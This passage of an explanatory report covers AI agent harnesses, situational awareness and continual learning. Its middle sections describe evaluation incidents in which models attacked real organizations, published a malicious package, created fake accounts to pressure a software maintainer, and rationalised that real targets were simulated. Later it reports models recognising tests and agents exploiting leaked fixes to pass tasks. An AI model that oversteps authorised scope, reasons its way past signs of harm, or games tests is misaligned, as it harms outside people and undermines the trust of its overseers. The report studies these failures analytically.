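Preserving reasoning also saved money and time. When Astra solved a game in both harnesses at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and took just over a quarter of the time.

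The gap persisted in newer models. In December, Faisal reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with its maker's own context features, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The two models were thus 20 points apart in the Standard harness but less than three points apart with their makers' features. Much of the difference between them in the Standard harness may therefore come from how well they choose what to write down, rather than how well they reason about the games.

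These results can mislead readers who compare models tested in different harnesses. When OpenAI launched Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW admitted making this mistake. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

### Finding what matters in a complete record

Even when a harness keeps everything, the agent still has to find the relevant part. Fox and colleagues tested the effect of giving an agent a full log on the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game. Their baseline was a programming agent that could write its own notes and programs but had no log. Adding the log raised GPT-5.5's average score from 24.0% to 41.2%, and the average gain across three models was 18 points. An agent with only the last 25 actions in its log scored between the baseline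 and the full-log version. Results varied a lot from run to run, and GPT-5.5 scored 60.1% when only the best of its five attempts at each game was counted.

They then took away some of the agent's tools while leaving the log complete:

| What the agent could do | Score |
|---|---|
| Read files | 23.1% |
| Also search for text patterns | 27.2% |
| Also run Python programs | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

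An agent that could only read the complete log did no better than one with no log and a full set of tools. Most of the improvement came with Python. Some of that probably came from better analysis of the current board, but the baseline agent also had Python and scored only 24.0%. Agents evidently do best with both the log and a way to search it.

The agent's own notes contributed much less than the log. When Fox and colleagues deleted everything the agent had saved after each turn, the score barely changed with the log, from 41.2% to 40.7%, but fell from 24.0% to 19.9% without it. Agents without a log used 59% of their tool calls to manage files, compared with 19% for those with one.

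Another test supports the distinction between handling context and having a large window. Fox and colleagues made the harness compact the history at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000. With the log, GPT-5.5 scored 44.3%, slightly higher than before, while the baseline's score fell. The same happened with Kimi K3 when they cut its limit from a million tokens to 100,000. A smaller window did little harm as long as the agent could look up what was no longer in it. GPT-5.5's slight rise was within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence of context rot.

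How much a record helps depends on the task. In the painting game described earlier, the board shows nearly everything the player needs, and the agent did well with or without the log. In another game, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and later levels require several ghosts to reach switches at the right times. The current board doesn't show where those ghosts will go, so the agent has to consult the history. The log also helped in a maze where the player moves two blocks at once. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on all five attempts with it and averaged 34.2% without it. The agent had written a program that modelled the maze and found routes of more than 50 moves.

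In NetHack, a dungeon game that can last more than 10,000 actions, a log gave only a modest improvement over the baseline within a single game, so length alone doesn't make a log valuable. Agents often know the game's conventions already, and a character who dies early leaves little history to search.

Faisal reports that Fox and colleagues' approach won first place in the foundation's 2026 paper competition. It scored about as well as the strongest specialized harnesses while using about a sixth to a quarter as many tokens.

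### How much of the gain is memory?

Harnesses do more than preserve information, so a higher score isn't always evidence of better context handling. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games in Nvidia's harness. OpenAI's two settings had raised the same model's score to only 38.3% on those games. Nvidia's harness required the model to attach a prediction to every batch of actions, so that each batch tested an idea, and let it simulate the game in code. Remembering what happened accounted for only part of the improvement, and the rest seems to have come from making the model test its ideas, as it did in Zeng and colleagues' harness.

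*Continual-ARC* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 65.8% of levels with a harness and 25.8% without one. It still solved 65.8% after the researchers wiped what the harness had stored, so the benefit came from how the harness made the model play.

Memory and tools don't guarantee a good score either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results on the public games, most of them reported by the developers. OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that ARC Prize adapted for the games and allowed to use memory and run code, scored 5.2%. A system that kept one growing conversation for each game and could call a separate program-builder scored 100%. The entries used different models and budgets, so their scores can't be used to rank memory methods.

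Outside these games, the choice between good harnesses may matter less. *HarnessFlow* (2026) compares three well-developed harnesses running GPT-5.4 on customer service, app use and programming, and their average scores were within three points of each other. With a different model, the gain over a plain starting harness was larger, at more than eight points. The 30-point gaps in ARC-AGI-3 are probably unusual because its Standard harness removes something that most working agents keep, and because a model can't rely on its training in these games.

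### Does the harness count as part of the agent?

If a model can do something only with the right software around it, it is unclear whether to credit the model with the ability. The foundation has argued for testing all models through the same minimal interface. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the aim is to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into building software for a particular task. For instance, the harness that had helped Claude Opus 4.6 so much on one game came from Duke University researchers who knew that game, and the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one.

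The foundation's own leaderboard includes an extreme case, the "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3%. It is described as "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness", so the score doesn't measure how well a model copes with unfamiliar surroundings.

OpenAI replied that benchmarks rarely measure a model by itself. Discarding the reasoning after every move is also a design choice, and it doesn't match how people use these models. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test that removes that reasoning will underestimate what the product can do.

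This argument has some merit, but if a model does badly because its training never required it to rely on its own notes, its ability to handle context is limited by its dependence on someone having prepared the right conditions. The Standard harness is an unfamiliar situation, and ARC Prize says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. Models have been getting better at this, with OpenAI's models rising from 7.8% to 70.3%.

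François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, accepted part of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings. ARC Prize's testing policy now treats the two harnesses as measuring different things and keeps their results separate. *RIFT* (2026), which tests how well agents can reconstruct simulated worlds, similarly runs models in their makers' harnesses, in one shared harness, and in a bare loop with a single tool and an uncompressed history.

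TNW objects that the 99.9% result came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. The difference matters to anyone who buys access to the model and builds their own software. It is less of a problem here than with a custom harness, because the features are documented and any developer can switch them on.

An agent's files can work like a person's notebook. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains. An agent's files can meet the same conditions if the agent can always access them and relies on them when it acts.

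But Otto wrote the notebook himself. If a friend had filled it with the answers to an exam, nobody would credit Otto with knowing the subject. The source of the contents matters, so a file of rules that an agent discovered during a game is very different from a strategy its developers wrote beforehand. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for this, because it would count knowledge built into the harness as part of the system's priors and lower the system's score.

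The comparison with people also affects which test conditions are fair. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so a model in PRO-LONG had tools they lacked. But the testers could remember their earlier thoughts, unlike a model whose reasoning is discarded after every action. Of the conditions tested, the Provider Adapter is probably closest to theirs, because it preserves reasoning and, under the foundation's default policy, adds no code tools.

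When assessing general agency, it makes sense to count a harness as part of the system if it was in place before the task and contains nothing specific to that task. Retained reasoning and compaction clearly qualify. PRO-LONG is less clear because its instructions include hints: the agent is playing a grid-based puzzle game, a higher score means it has cleared a level, and it could look for connected shapes on the board. The baseline agent received the same hints, so they can't explain the 17 points that GPT-5.5 gained from the log, but they may well have raised both scores.

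## Situational awareness: knowing what one is and where one is acting

Situational awareness is an agent's usable knowledge of what it is and where it is acting. An agent can keep a perfect record of its task and still be wrong about where the task is taking place. For example, an agent moving a company's accounts to new software might have every invoice but not realize that it is connected to the live system rather than a practice copy, so a payment it meant as a test would send real money to a supplier.

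The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1995, the engineer Mica Endsley divided situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. A pilot reads the fuel gauge, understands that the fuel is too low for this point in the flight, and predicts that the plane won't reach its destination. Endsley kept all three levels separate from deciding what to do, since a pilot can choose badly despite understanding the situation perfectly, or get lucky despite misunderstanding it.

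For AI systems, the term also covers a system's knowledge of itself, though none of the definitions below requires consciousness. People can be assumed to know what they are, but a language model learns mostly from text by and about people, so it might know a lot about AI systems without applying any of it to itself. In 2022, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the term for a hypothetical system that understood that it was a model in training, how the training worked and what its developers wanted. She worried that such a system might behave well only because it knew that good behaviour earned rewards. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues defined the term more narrowly, calling a model situationally aware if it knows that it is a model and can recognize whether it is in testing or in real use. Rudolf Laine and colleagues widened this in 2024 to a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

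### Four abilities under one name

The accounts agent would need four different things to avoid sending the payment by mistake:

- **Facts about the world.** Companies often keep a practice copy of their accounts, and payments from the live system are hard to reverse.
- **Facts about itself.** It is a language model in a harness, its commands take effect immediately, and its training ended months ago, so some of what it learned is out of date.
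- **Recognition of its present circumstances.** The server's address and this morning's bank transactions show that this is the live system.
- **Action on that recognition.** It doesn't send the test payment.

A model can store facts of the first two kinds in its weights before the task begins. It has to infer the third kind from its context, because no training text could have specified which system it would be connected to today. For the fourth, the agent has to make a correct inference and change what it does as a result.

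### Testing what a model knows about itself

The best-known test is Laine and colleagues' Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 12,000 questions in seven categories.

| Category | What the model has to do | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Answer questions about language models and about itself, such as who made it | Facts about itself |
| Influence | Judge how it could affect the world | Facts about itself |
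| Introspection | Predict its own output, such as the first token it would produce for a given prompt | Facts about itself |
| Stages | Tell whether a text comes from training, a test or real use | Recognition |
| Self-recognition | Tell its own writing from a person's | Recognition |
| Identity leverage | Follow an instruction that depends on which model it is | Action |
| Anti-imitation | Do something that human text doesn't demonstrate, such as producing one word 70% of the time and another 30% | Action |

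In the 2024 paper, every model did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks. People set that baseline by answering in the role of a language model, so it measures how well an informed person can reason about a language model. The models tested are now several generations old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest.

A model may answer the simpler questions correctly by repeating memorized text. Developers train chatbots to say what they are and who made them. Models trained on ChatGPT's output have sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT, so such statements can have little to do with the system producing them. Laine and colleagues found that models trained as chat assistants did better on their dataset than the same models before that training, although the two were about equal on general knowledge. Post-training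 therefore teaches models about themselves, but we can't tell from this result whether they learned facts they can use or only lines to recite.

People know their date of birth only because somebody told them, so it isn't a defect for a model to learn facts about itself from text. The important question is whether the model connects those facts to anything else. Berglund and colleagues tested this by training models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always answers in German, without any examples of Pangolin doing so. When the researchers then asked the model to respond as Pangolin to a question in English, it could answer in German. This worked only if the training contained many rewordings of the description, and it worked better in larger models. A model can turn a written fact about a system into behaviour when it takes itself to be that system,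 but a single mention may not be enough.

Memorization helps less with facts that are specific to the current setup. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published eleven tasks that require an agent to reason about itself and its surroundings. For example, an agent might have to discover a limit on how much text it can take in and then work around it. Knowing that language models have limited context windows isn't enough, because the agent needs to know its own limit in that setup. None of the models tested showed situational awareness at a level the researchers considered concerning. Those models were from early 2025, so the result can't be assumed to hold for models of late 2026.

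### Telling a test from real use

Researchers have studied the ability to recognize evaluations more than any other form of situational awareness, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and records of agents at work from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. Given one random example of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would assign the higher likelihood to the actual test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both models and people recognized agent tests more easily than chat tests.

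This measure improves on counting how often a model says "this is a test", because a model that always said so would score no better than chance on it. But the measure still doesn't separate inference from memory. A model may recognize a question from a published exam because it has read the exam, which wouldn't help it recognize a new test.

Models also raise the possibility of a test without being asked. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Such figures come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be used to rank models. They also combine several kinds of suspicion. For example, a model can know from its instructions that it is in a cybersecurity exercise but not know whether the computers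 it reaches are real or whether the researchers are testing its skill or its conduct.

### Anthropic's incidents

In the summer of 2026, several models were wrong about where they were acting, or behaved as if they were, during a "capture the flag" exercise. In this exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. Attacking anyone else is a crime, so the same command can be right or badly wrong depending on whose computers it affects.

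In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during these evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic at first said the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* revised this explanation and added a fourth incident, which Anthropic had not yet studied in depth. Anthropic now thinks it was wrong to make such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

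In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Probably all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages. The model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as simulated throughout the run. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the result of each action, without the history, and the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

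This comparison is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the separate copies hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access and so lacked a good reason to expect a simulation. Someone told they are in a flight simulator is right to assume, at least for a while, that a convincing runway is just good graphics. The 79% figure shows that the model could recognize the evidence, but it doesn't by itself show that the model weighed it unfairly.

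The change in the model's answers over time is better evidence of bias. Anthropic stopped the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, much as Endsley tested pilots by freezing a flight simulator and questioning them. Shortly after it committed to its plan, the model acknowledged possible real effects in up to 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went out. Signs that the internet was real accumulated over the same period, so an unbiased reasoner should have acknowledged real effects more often. The model was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when told that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read.

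Whatever the model believed seems to have had little influence on its actions. Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan. The share of reruns in which it said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its permitted surroundings about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live host on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of reruns.

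The other two cases went wrong differently. An unreleased research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically. After long testing whether the internet it could reach was real, the model concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It attacked neighbouring systems on that assumption until it noticed a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. It stopped partly by luck, since when Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. But it backed off every time if its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real.

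Knowing where one is acting includes knowing what one has permission to do there. Claude Opus 4.7 lacked only that part in an exercise with a fictional target. It correctly recognized that the company it was targeting was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise's network. The model almost never questioned this assumption, although it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

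### The UK incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, had a similar incident in July, except that it had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

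iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that GitHub, the site that hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real", but the model still treated the developers it found there as part of the exercise. In another run, it left login details and instructions for other agents taking the same test. This shows that it could use accurate information about its circumstances when doing so helped with the task.

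Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute's researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. They took the summary that compaction had produced just before the attack and added as many as 16 differently worded clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses to its commands, or asked it about its situation.

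About four of the clarifications were enough for the model to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 in place, it continued the attack, or preparations for one, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, in which one plain sentence was enough to stop the upload. Timing may explain much of the difference. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own work followed it. The institute's clarifications were in a summary at the start of a much longer stretch of work. By the time the model acted, it may have been following its own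 recent steps more than the summary.

Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and judged 15 types to be clearly invalid. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, but many human programmers have such files. Another was the circular argument that the maintainer couldn't be a stranger because a proper exercise would never involve attacking one. The model sometimes also took dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it had been released in June 2026. A system that understands that people will use it after its training data ends should expect to see later dates. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, which is why the researchers call this motivated reasoning.

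Other models also showed the gap between words and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question's wording. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, all made by Anthropic.

### Did knowledge, inference or its use in action fail?

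| Case | Relevant knowledge | Inference about its circumstances | Use in action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's incident | Present | Failed: it explained away signs that the internet was real | Failed: stronger signs changed its statements but not its actions |
| Research model | Present | Failed: it concluded that it was in a replica | Mostly worked once it accepted that the target was real |
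| Opus 4.7 | Present | Partly failed: it knew the company was real but assumed it had permission | Worked when clues about permission were added |
| Mythos 5, UK incident | Present | Failed at first, but was mostly correct when asked after clarifications | Failed |

All the models knew what a real website or company looks like and that attacking a stranger causes harm, so lack of knowledge explains none of these cases. The research model and Opus 4.7 mainly needed to get better at inferring their situation, since both tended to change course once they understood it. Mythos 5 is more worrying because it often didn't change course even after it understood its situation.

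But a correct answer to a question doesn't prove that the model was using that knowledge while it worked, since the question itself may have prompted the model to consider it. In the UK institute's replication, models explicitly reasoned about harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. So in many runs the model may never have considered whether anyone would be hurt, which is different from knowing the answer and ignoring it.

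Anthropic examined Mythos 5 with tools that translate a network's internal activity into words. Of the 234 actions where the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, 44 also showed an internal signal that it was real. These tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic considers the evidence weak. If the signal is genuine, the network contained some relevant knowledge that did not appear in its written reasoning. Under the definition used here, that knowledge would count as situational awareness only if the model could use it to guide its actions.

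### Better conduct or better recognition of tests?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises where a similar attack was possible. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for Anthropic's later models, at 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. It rose across OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

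The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment (reliably acting as developers intend) and how much from recognizing the test. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already far better than earlier models at knowing when it was being tested. UK AISI gives the same caveat about separate tests in which Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research.

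GPT-5.5 also never attempted to deliver an attack, but the main explanation in its reasoning was practical obstacles. This may partly explain why OpenAI's more capable later models went further.

GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs of the simulated exercises that the results of its commands were fabricated. Other models made the same statement in the real incidents, where it was false. A high rate in simulations is therefore evidence of situational awareness only if the rate in real use is low. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a rate of 0.76% for its own staff's use of a related model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

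Even a low rate of false alarms can make such statements unreliable. Suppose a model outputs "I am in a simulation" in 90% of simulations and 1% of real tasks, and one task in a hundred is a simulation. In 10,000 tasks, the statement would be true 90 times and false 99 times. More than half of these statements would be false, and any action the model based on a false one would affect real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as unreal.

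### Is situational awareness necessary for general agency?

An agent needs some situational awareness whenever two situations look alike but call for different actions. Suppose the accounts agent is connected to a practice copy in 90% of cases and to the live system in the other 10%. Testing the payment function gains 1 unit in the practice copy and loses 100 in the live system. Always running the test yields 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 units on average, and never running it yields 0. If checking which system it is in loses 0.1 units, an agent that always checks and tests only in the practice copy averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8. An agent that can't tell the two systems apart has to choose between the first two policies, however good it is at accounting.

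An agent also needs to know facts about itself. If it doesn't know whether it will remember today's work tomorrow, it can't decide how much to write down. If it overestimates how much it can read at once, it will make plans that it can't carry out. A narrow system can do without such knowledge because its designers have fixed its circumstances in advance. AlphaZero, for example, doesn't need to work out whether a move will affect anything except the game. The more an agent's situations vary, the less its designers can fix in advance.

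The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are only an apparent counterexample to the need for situational awareness. Models learned to win them without needing to know much about themselves, but the games were recognizable as games, and moves in them affected nothing outside. A good score is evidence that a system can learn how its surroundings work when its actions have no effects beyond them.

A stronger objection is that something other than the model could supply the awareness, as it can with the other components of agency. A harness could block all payments until a person approves them, so the model wouldn't need to know which system it was using. Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. This shows that the requirement applies to the whole system rather than to the model alone. The requirement remains, however,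 because whoever sets up the barrier has to foresee the danger, and general agency concerns situations that nobody foresaw. When Anthropic's barrier failed, the outcome depended on the models.

An agent has to know what its actions will affect and what it has permission to do, but for most purposes it doesn't seem to need to know whether it is being evaluated. An agent that behaved the same way in either case would lose little by not knowing, and it would be much easier to evaluate. In practice, the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, because the signs that a company is fictional are often also signs of a test. An agent that ignored those signs and treated every target as a real company that hadn't given permission would have to refuse legitimate security exercises.

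### Why it isn't enough

Situational awareness is also far from sufficient for general agency. A model could answer every question in Laine and colleagues' dataset and still be unable to learn a new task or carry out a plan. Endsley's distinction between understanding a situation and deciding what to do also applies. In the UK experiment, an unusually clear example, the model could describe the harm correctly but still carried on.

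A system also has to keep acting on what it recognizes about its situation as the work continues. Each step Mythos 5 took on its own made the reminder about scope less likely to stop it. The reminder was still in its context window, so a longer memory wouldn't solve this problem.

Finally, an agent needs an acceptable option once it has recognized its situation. Anthropic's research model had no way to end its exercise after its target shut down, so it searched for another target. Anthropic reran that part with one change to the instructions: the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model ended the task in every run, within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

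## Learning that lasts from one task to the next

An accounts agent can move a company's records to new software without a mistake and still start its next job there knowing nothing about the company. A human accountant learns about the company as she works. In her first week, she knows accounting but not the firm. She can follow an explanation in a meeting and apply it that afternoon, but she relies on a handbook for everything else. After six months, she rarely opens the handbook. She notices that an invoice looks wrong before she can say why, and she ignores a few of the handbook's rules because she has learned they no longer apply.

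Following the explanation is like in-context learning, which lasts only as long as the context does. The handbook is like stored notes, which stay outside the model until the harness puts them back into the context window for a later task. By the sixth month, the accountant has shown continual learning, because she has gained lasting knowledge and skill from her work without losing what she knew before.

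*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares ten ways to set up an agent, some of which let it learn from experience. It checks whether the agent gets better at new tasks, whether learning them makes it worse at earlier ones, and whether new evidence leads it to revise a rule that used to work. A system with fixed weights could pass all these checks if it kept good enough notes, and much of the dispute about continual learning is over whether notes can be that good.

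### Why the weights stay fixed

The obvious way to make learning last is to keep training the model while people use it. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two, and found that it lost most of what it had learned about adding one.

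A network with two weights can show the cause. Suppose it predicts how many days a company has to pay an invoice by adding one weight if the supplier is foreign and another if the invoice is large. Both weights start at zero. Training first on only large foreign invoices, which are due in 30 days, raises each weight to 15. Training next on only small foreign invoices, also due in 30 days, raises the first weight to 30 but doesn't change the second, because none of these invoices is large. The network now predicts 45 days for a large foreign invoice, so the company pays 15 days late.

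Weights of 30 and 0 would have been right for both kinds of invoice, and training on a mixture would have found them. Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, but this means keeping the old data and paying to train on it again. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed another remedy, which slows changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Protecting more weights this way leaves the model less able to learn new tasks.

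Keeping a separate copy of a model for each user would also be expensive. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for 100 million users would need six million terabytes. Providers would lose the savings they get from running many users' requests through the same weights at once. They could instead store a small set of extra weights for each user, or put everyone's lessons into one shared model, but a shared model might reveal one company's confidential dealings to another.

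Feedback is also poor in most jobs. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but if an agent pays a supplier twice and the supplier doesn't mention it, the job looks like a success. Even when a complaint arrives weeks later, the agent can rarely tell from it which of several hundred decisions was wrong.

Finally, a developer's safety tests apply only to the weights it tested. A model that kept changing might lose its good behaviour after release, or a malicious user might train that behaviour out of it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, accept that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own would give people fewer chances to intervene. They also think continued learning could make agents safer, because a fixed system can become badly suited to a changing world, while a learning agent could notice that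 its behaviour was upsetting people and stop. That benefit depends on the agent drawing the right lesson from people's reactions.

### The argument that this is the main thing missing

The best-known version of this argument comes from the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with editing, and found them mediocre at tasks that should have suited them. The essay's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

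1. Employees are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, and less because of raw intelligence.
2. Language models don't improve in this way. They can pick up a user's taste during a session, but they lose it when the session ends.
3. Written notes can't replace practice. Nobody could teach the saxophone by letting each student try once, then sending them away and giving the next student written instructions about what went wrong.
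4. Fine-tuning can't replace it either, because somebody has to build a training exercise for each part of the job. Patel's human editors improved by noticing many small things for themselves.
5. There is no obvious way to add continuous learning to current models, so it will probably take years.

Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gives even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor will understand a channel as well after six months as a human editor would.

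Silver and Sutton reach a similar conclusion by looking at training data. They argue that models have nearly used up what they can learn from human examples in mathematics, programming and science, and that imitation can't take a system far beyond human knowledge. They want agents to learn from years of continuous experience, with rewards based on results in the world. For example, a health assistant's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep rather than on an expert's opinion of its advice.

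Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This shows how much a system can gain from its own experience, but that experience came during training, and the checker gave perfect feedback. Silver and Sutton argue for learning from experience but leave open where the system should store what it learns, since they say in a footnote that an agent can adapt by changing its weights or within its context.

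According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first round. Sutton has also founded a company, Oak Lab, with a former student to build agents that never stop learning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. One of the lab's premises is that any agent will always need to update its picture of the world, because the world is so much more complex than the agent.

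Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, supports this view less clearly. In 2025, he listed continual learning among the abilities that AI systems still lacked. In a talk at MIT on 3 December 2026, however, he named two other gaps, which were consistency, since models still make mistakes on basic questions, and originality, such as coming up with a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis. 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the talk, reports that he thinks AGI may be only a few years away.

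The usual reply to Patel is that long context windows, notes and frequent retraining will together let AI systems carry what they learn from one task to the next. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, adds that the limitations exist only for people who aren't fully using the tools. Experiments from 2026 test most of these claims.

### Do agents get better with use?

In *No Reset* (2026), Froger, Bettini and colleagues, most of them at Meta, examined Patel's second premise using two existing tests. Agents normally get a fresh start for every task, but here they worked through a series of tasks in a single session, keeping their conversation and files. In one test, agents run errands on a simulated smartphone, with up to 20 tasks per session. In the other, SWE-Bench Pro, they fix reported faults in real software projects, with up to 40 tasks from the same project per session. The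 tasks and the marking stayed the same, so the researchers could compare each result with the result for the same task after a fresh start.

An AI agent should get better with experience, as an accountant gets better at processing invoices. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well when continuing from earlier tasks as when starting fresh, with average success rates within two percentage points. DeepSeek v4 Pro's average fell by 5.9 points. GPT-5.4 also became less reliable on the programming tasks. Its average barely changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

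The agents nevertheless learned from experience to work with less effort. They produced 20% to 60% less output than when they started each task fresh. On the programming tasks, they inspected about a quarter to a third fewer files before making changes, because they were already familiar with the code. The two stronger models saved this effort without losing accuracy. However, the models had to process a longer history each time, which offset part of the saving.

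Experience also caused new mistakes. In one smartphone session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The agent reused the saved script in later tasks without checking whether there were more than 130 contacts. Across the three models, runs using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs using scripts that checked they had retrieved everything. Part of this difference may come from the tasks that led agents to write each kind of script.

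Agents that learn from one task to the next can also learn to cheat. In a pilot run that the researchers excluded from their results, a setup error left the official fixes in the software's hidden history. The agents found them during the early tasks and reached 100% success by the third task. This never happened when agents started each task fresh, because every reset erased the discovery.

These results don't fully settle whether agents can improve with use. Froger and colleagues chose tasks that an agent could solve without any history, so experience could help less than it would in most jobs. The three models were also several months behind the best ones of late 2026.

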